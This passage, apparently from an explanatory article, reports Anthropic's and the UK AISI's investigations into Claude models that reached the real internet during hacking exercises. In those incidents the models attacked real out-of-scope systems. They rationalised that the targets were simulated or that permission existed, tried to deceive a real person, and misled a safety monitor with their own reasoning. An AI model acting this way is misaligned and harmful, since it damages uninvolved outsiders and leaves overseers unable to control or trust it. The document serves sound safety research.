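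At action 67, adding signs of reality raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still took out-of-scope actions in about 45 per cent of replays, whether the researchers added signs of reality, signs of simulation or nothing. At action 58, that share ranged from about 74 to 89 per cent, with no clear effect from the added signs. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at the real thing "or a very complete simulation" and that it was "proceeding regardless".

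This looks like strong evidence against the view that the belief drove the action, but its strength depends on how much the model's credence changed. When the researchers added a question at the end of each replay, the model acknowledged an effect on real people or systems in only 17 per cent of the replays with signs of reality, compared with 10 per cent of the unedited ones and 3 per cent of those with signs of simulation. The error bars were wide. A model that mentions a possibility in 88 per cent of replays may still consider it unlikely. If its credence in a real target rose only from 1 per cent to 3, say, it had little reason to act differently.

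Continuing is hard to excuse at anything much higher. Let *c* be the agent's credence that the target is real, and let *H* be the harm to outsiders, measured in units of what the agent gains by finishing the exercise. Continuing has a positive expected utility only if

(1 − c) × 1 − c × H > 0, or H < (1 − c) / c.

An agent that thinks reality and simulation are equally likely and carries on anyway must give less weight to harming a stranger than to finding the flag. Its main fault is caring too little about the harm, which is what Anthropic means by recklessness, rather than holding a false belief. Correcting its belief would help only if that pushed *c* very close to 1.

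One edit did make the model abandon its original route in every replay. The researchers added a line to the output stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22 per cent of the replays, the model then looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

That result shows that the belief mattered to some extent, because a model acting purely out of habit would have ignored the line. But a biased reasoner would also have accepted the line, because it needs ambiguous evidence to find an excuse. Biased reasoning also fits the 22 per cent of replays rather well, because in those Mythos 5 kept the plan and looked for a setting in which it would be harmless.

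The model had also made little effort to find out whether the internet was real or simulated, and it never tested this systematically after reaching it. In five places, it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way, although it never did this when considering a harmful action.

### A reminder that wears off

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a message just before points where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. The message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that Mythos 5 should not touch any others, but it did not address whether the environment was real.

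When this message was the last thing the model had read, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. When the model had taken one turn since the message, it stopped in 55 per cent, after two turns in 45 per cent and after three in 40 per cent. Without the message, it never stopped.

The reminder contained no information about whether the internet was real. Mythos 5 could have stopped while still believing it was in a simulation, so the false belief alone didn't compel it to continue. The wording of the reminder also hadn't changed, and the rule still applied after three turns. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to continue a course of action because it had already begun it, and suspected that this "momentum effect" contributed to its biased reading of new evidence. The same pattern appeared in the two other incidents the company examined closely.

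A more mundane explanation is that language models may give more weight to the most recent text. Someone could test this by placing three turns of unrelated text between the reminder and the decision. If the reminder's effect weakened as much, the model's own activity would not be the cause. Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness in the resampling experiments. They restart the model partway through, so some of its misbehaviour may come from the harmful actions already in the record.

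### Signs inside the model

Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model had not put into words, using two tools that interpret the model's activations. A *natural language autoencoder* describes the activations in a paragraph of text. The *template lens* measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

Mythos 5 referred to a simulated environment in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the model's nearby words did not. The template lens picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text.

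Neither figure means much by itself. An autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the 19 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how often that happens. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one case the tool described a "real" web page having loaded, which may only mean that the page worked.

The autoencoder also described 103 of the model's 2,430 reassuring answers (4 per cent) as rationalisations, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing a justification for continuing, so that description would fit whether or not the model was sincere. Anthropic treats these results as weak support for its other findings and as inconclusive on their own.

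In the other experiments, Anthropic used language models to grade most of the answers and actions, and its researchers could not check every grade by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than individual rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should err the same way in both. The fall from 90 to 40 per cent with the reminder is therefore more reliable than the claim that Mythos 5 recognised reality in exactly 1 per cent of cases.

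### A model that checked and a model that knew

Two other Claude models had reached the real internet from exercises run by the same firm, and they went wrong in different ways. One was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise, it used about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the internet it could reach was real. It ran tests, decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and then broke into a system it believed was part of the exercise.

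The model in the run judged 31 per cent of the evidence from this period to be a sign of reality, 38 per cent a sign of a simulation and 24 per cent ambiguous. Fresh instances judged 66 per cent to be a sign of reality. When the researchers replayed the period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75 per cent of the time, so its original conclusion was not a fluke. Unlike Mythos 5, it had investigated the question, and some of the evidence really was puzzling, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. When the researchers later asked whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time.

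Near the end, the research model recognised the name of a real company and left that company's system alone. In July Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when the model was restarted at the same point and followed for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5 per cent of the time, which made the original decision look more like luck. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would need about 12 stretches to have an even chance of stopping. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop.

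Claude Opus 4.7, the other model, recognised that it was dealing with a real company. It had failed to find the flag on its fictional target, then came across a real business with almost the same name. When the researchers asked, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, but 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. It assumed that the organisers had arranged this with the company. Anthropic's researchers changed what each model read or thought, and recorded how often it then left the real target alone.

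| Model | What the researchers changed | Share of replays in which it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Nothing | 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Made the company look fictional | 0% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | 100% |
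| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was years old | 33% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note to the instructions forbidding access | 100% |

These results are the strongest evidence that the research model's beliefs drove its actions. When the researchers wrote the belief into its reasoning, it acted on that belief every time. But something else was steering it towards the belief that let it continue. In replays where all the evidence clearly showed that the targets were real, it never attacked them, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. When new instructions let it give up without a penalty, it always abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target had gone. It seems to have needed to believe in the simulation partly because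 it had no way to quit.

Opus 4.7 acted because it believed it had permission. A notice forbidding access made a difference, but more proof that the company was real did not, since the model already accepted that. Its belief in permission was weak, though. Whenever it was asked who exactly had authorised it, it admitted that nobody had.

It also put the probability that the company had no connection with the exercise at 25 per cent on average. By the formula above, going ahead made sense only if harming an uninvolved company mattered less than three times as much as finding the flag. So even if Opus 4.7 believed what it said, its beliefs don't excuse what it did.

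A fourth incident, which Anthropic found only in August, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. It then intruded on an outside system that it mistook for part of the exercise. It never described its surroundings as simulated, so it didn't need that belief to do harm.

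### Where the habit may have come from

Mythos 5 had learned much of what it knew about acting in the world through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Many of those tasks took place on imitation websites, so Mythos 5 may have come to expect simulations everywhere. Blair made a similar guess about Gemini 3, that it had come to expect tests.

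Anthropic searched the training records for cases where Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that nothing was real. It found them in about 0.025 per cent of episodes, mostly in flawed tasks that had no legitimate solution. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway". These excuses became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded them. Milder biased reasoning, such as arguing that nobody would check whether it had followed a rule, appeared in about 2 to 3 per cent of episodes. Anthropic found no single cause.

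Anthropic found that it could reduce the habit with training tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, where the model scored well only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without. Its staff preferred using the version without them, and Anthropic released that one, a decision it now regards as a mistake.

In a later experiment, researchers gave a half-trained copy of the model a wider range of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version of Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. These tasks teach a model when to stop, not how to recognise the real internet, so if they also reduce bias in how it reads evidence, the bias probably came at least partly from the model's difficulty in stopping.

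### Newer models, tested in a real simulation

To see how later models would behave, Anthropic recreated the incident with a realistic simulated internet and an exercise that could not be solved within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of its 150 runs. The figures were 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

In every harmful run, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. The newer models did less harm partly because they concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and partly because they were less willing to do harm after reaching that conclusion.

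But this time the models were in a simulation, so their belief was true. The messages from "people" were machine-written, and a model that noticed they read that way would have had good reason to conclude it was in a simulation. The test therefore can't show whether a model was rationalising or was just hard to fool. The program running the test was also set up to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary exercise.

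Replays of the real incidents avoid the first of these problems, though they put a model in the middle of another model's work. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 per cent and Mythos 5 in 23 per cent. But in the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back.

Models released since then do better still. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an enclosure meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside. Most of the tasks could not be solved within the sandbox. Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39 per cent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The models came in the same order in Siren, a separate Anthropic test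 described in Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), and they tried to cross the boundary less often when the instructions stated the rules.

Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. This makes its good results harder to interpret, because a model that thinks it is being graded may behave better. The same suspicion can also make behavior worse, as it did when Mythos 5 thought that nothing was real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and British government researchers disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' improvement.

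### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Those British researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had an incident of its own with Mythos 5 in July 2026. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried and failed to deceive a real person who maintained a piece of public software.

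Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this incident for AISI. They put the model back into simulated copies of the test and either let it act or asked it about the consequences. Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its actions contradicted its stated beliefs more clearly here than in any of Anthropic's replays, although these tests were also simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. The behaviour was much stronger in Mythos 5. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that it began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, compared with 0 to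 13 per cent for three other models.

The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports two further findings. AISI repeatedly edited the summary of the model's earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. And whenever Mythos 5 gave a wrong justification, it claimed that real people were simulated, never the reverse. Careless reasoning would produce errors in both directions, so errors that all permit the attack look like bias, though a very strong expectation of being in a simulation could also produce them.

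The first of these findings conflicts with Anthropic's, in which a single plain statement made Mythos 5 give up its original route every time. Where the statement appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic put it in the latest output, while AISI put it in a summary of past work, and the experiment with reminders suggests that Mythos 5 acts on what it has just read and soon overrides the rest.

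Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to check Anthropic's analysis of its own incidents, which AISI's work doesn't do. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Two METR publications from that autumn cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies entirely on a document that Anthropic wrote in August. A longer METR report in November covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation of the incidents. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers with access to the model can repeat the replays.

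Mythos 5's professed belief also misled another model. Anthropic uses a version of Claude to read transcripts afterwards and flag dangerous behaviour. When this monitor read the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent.
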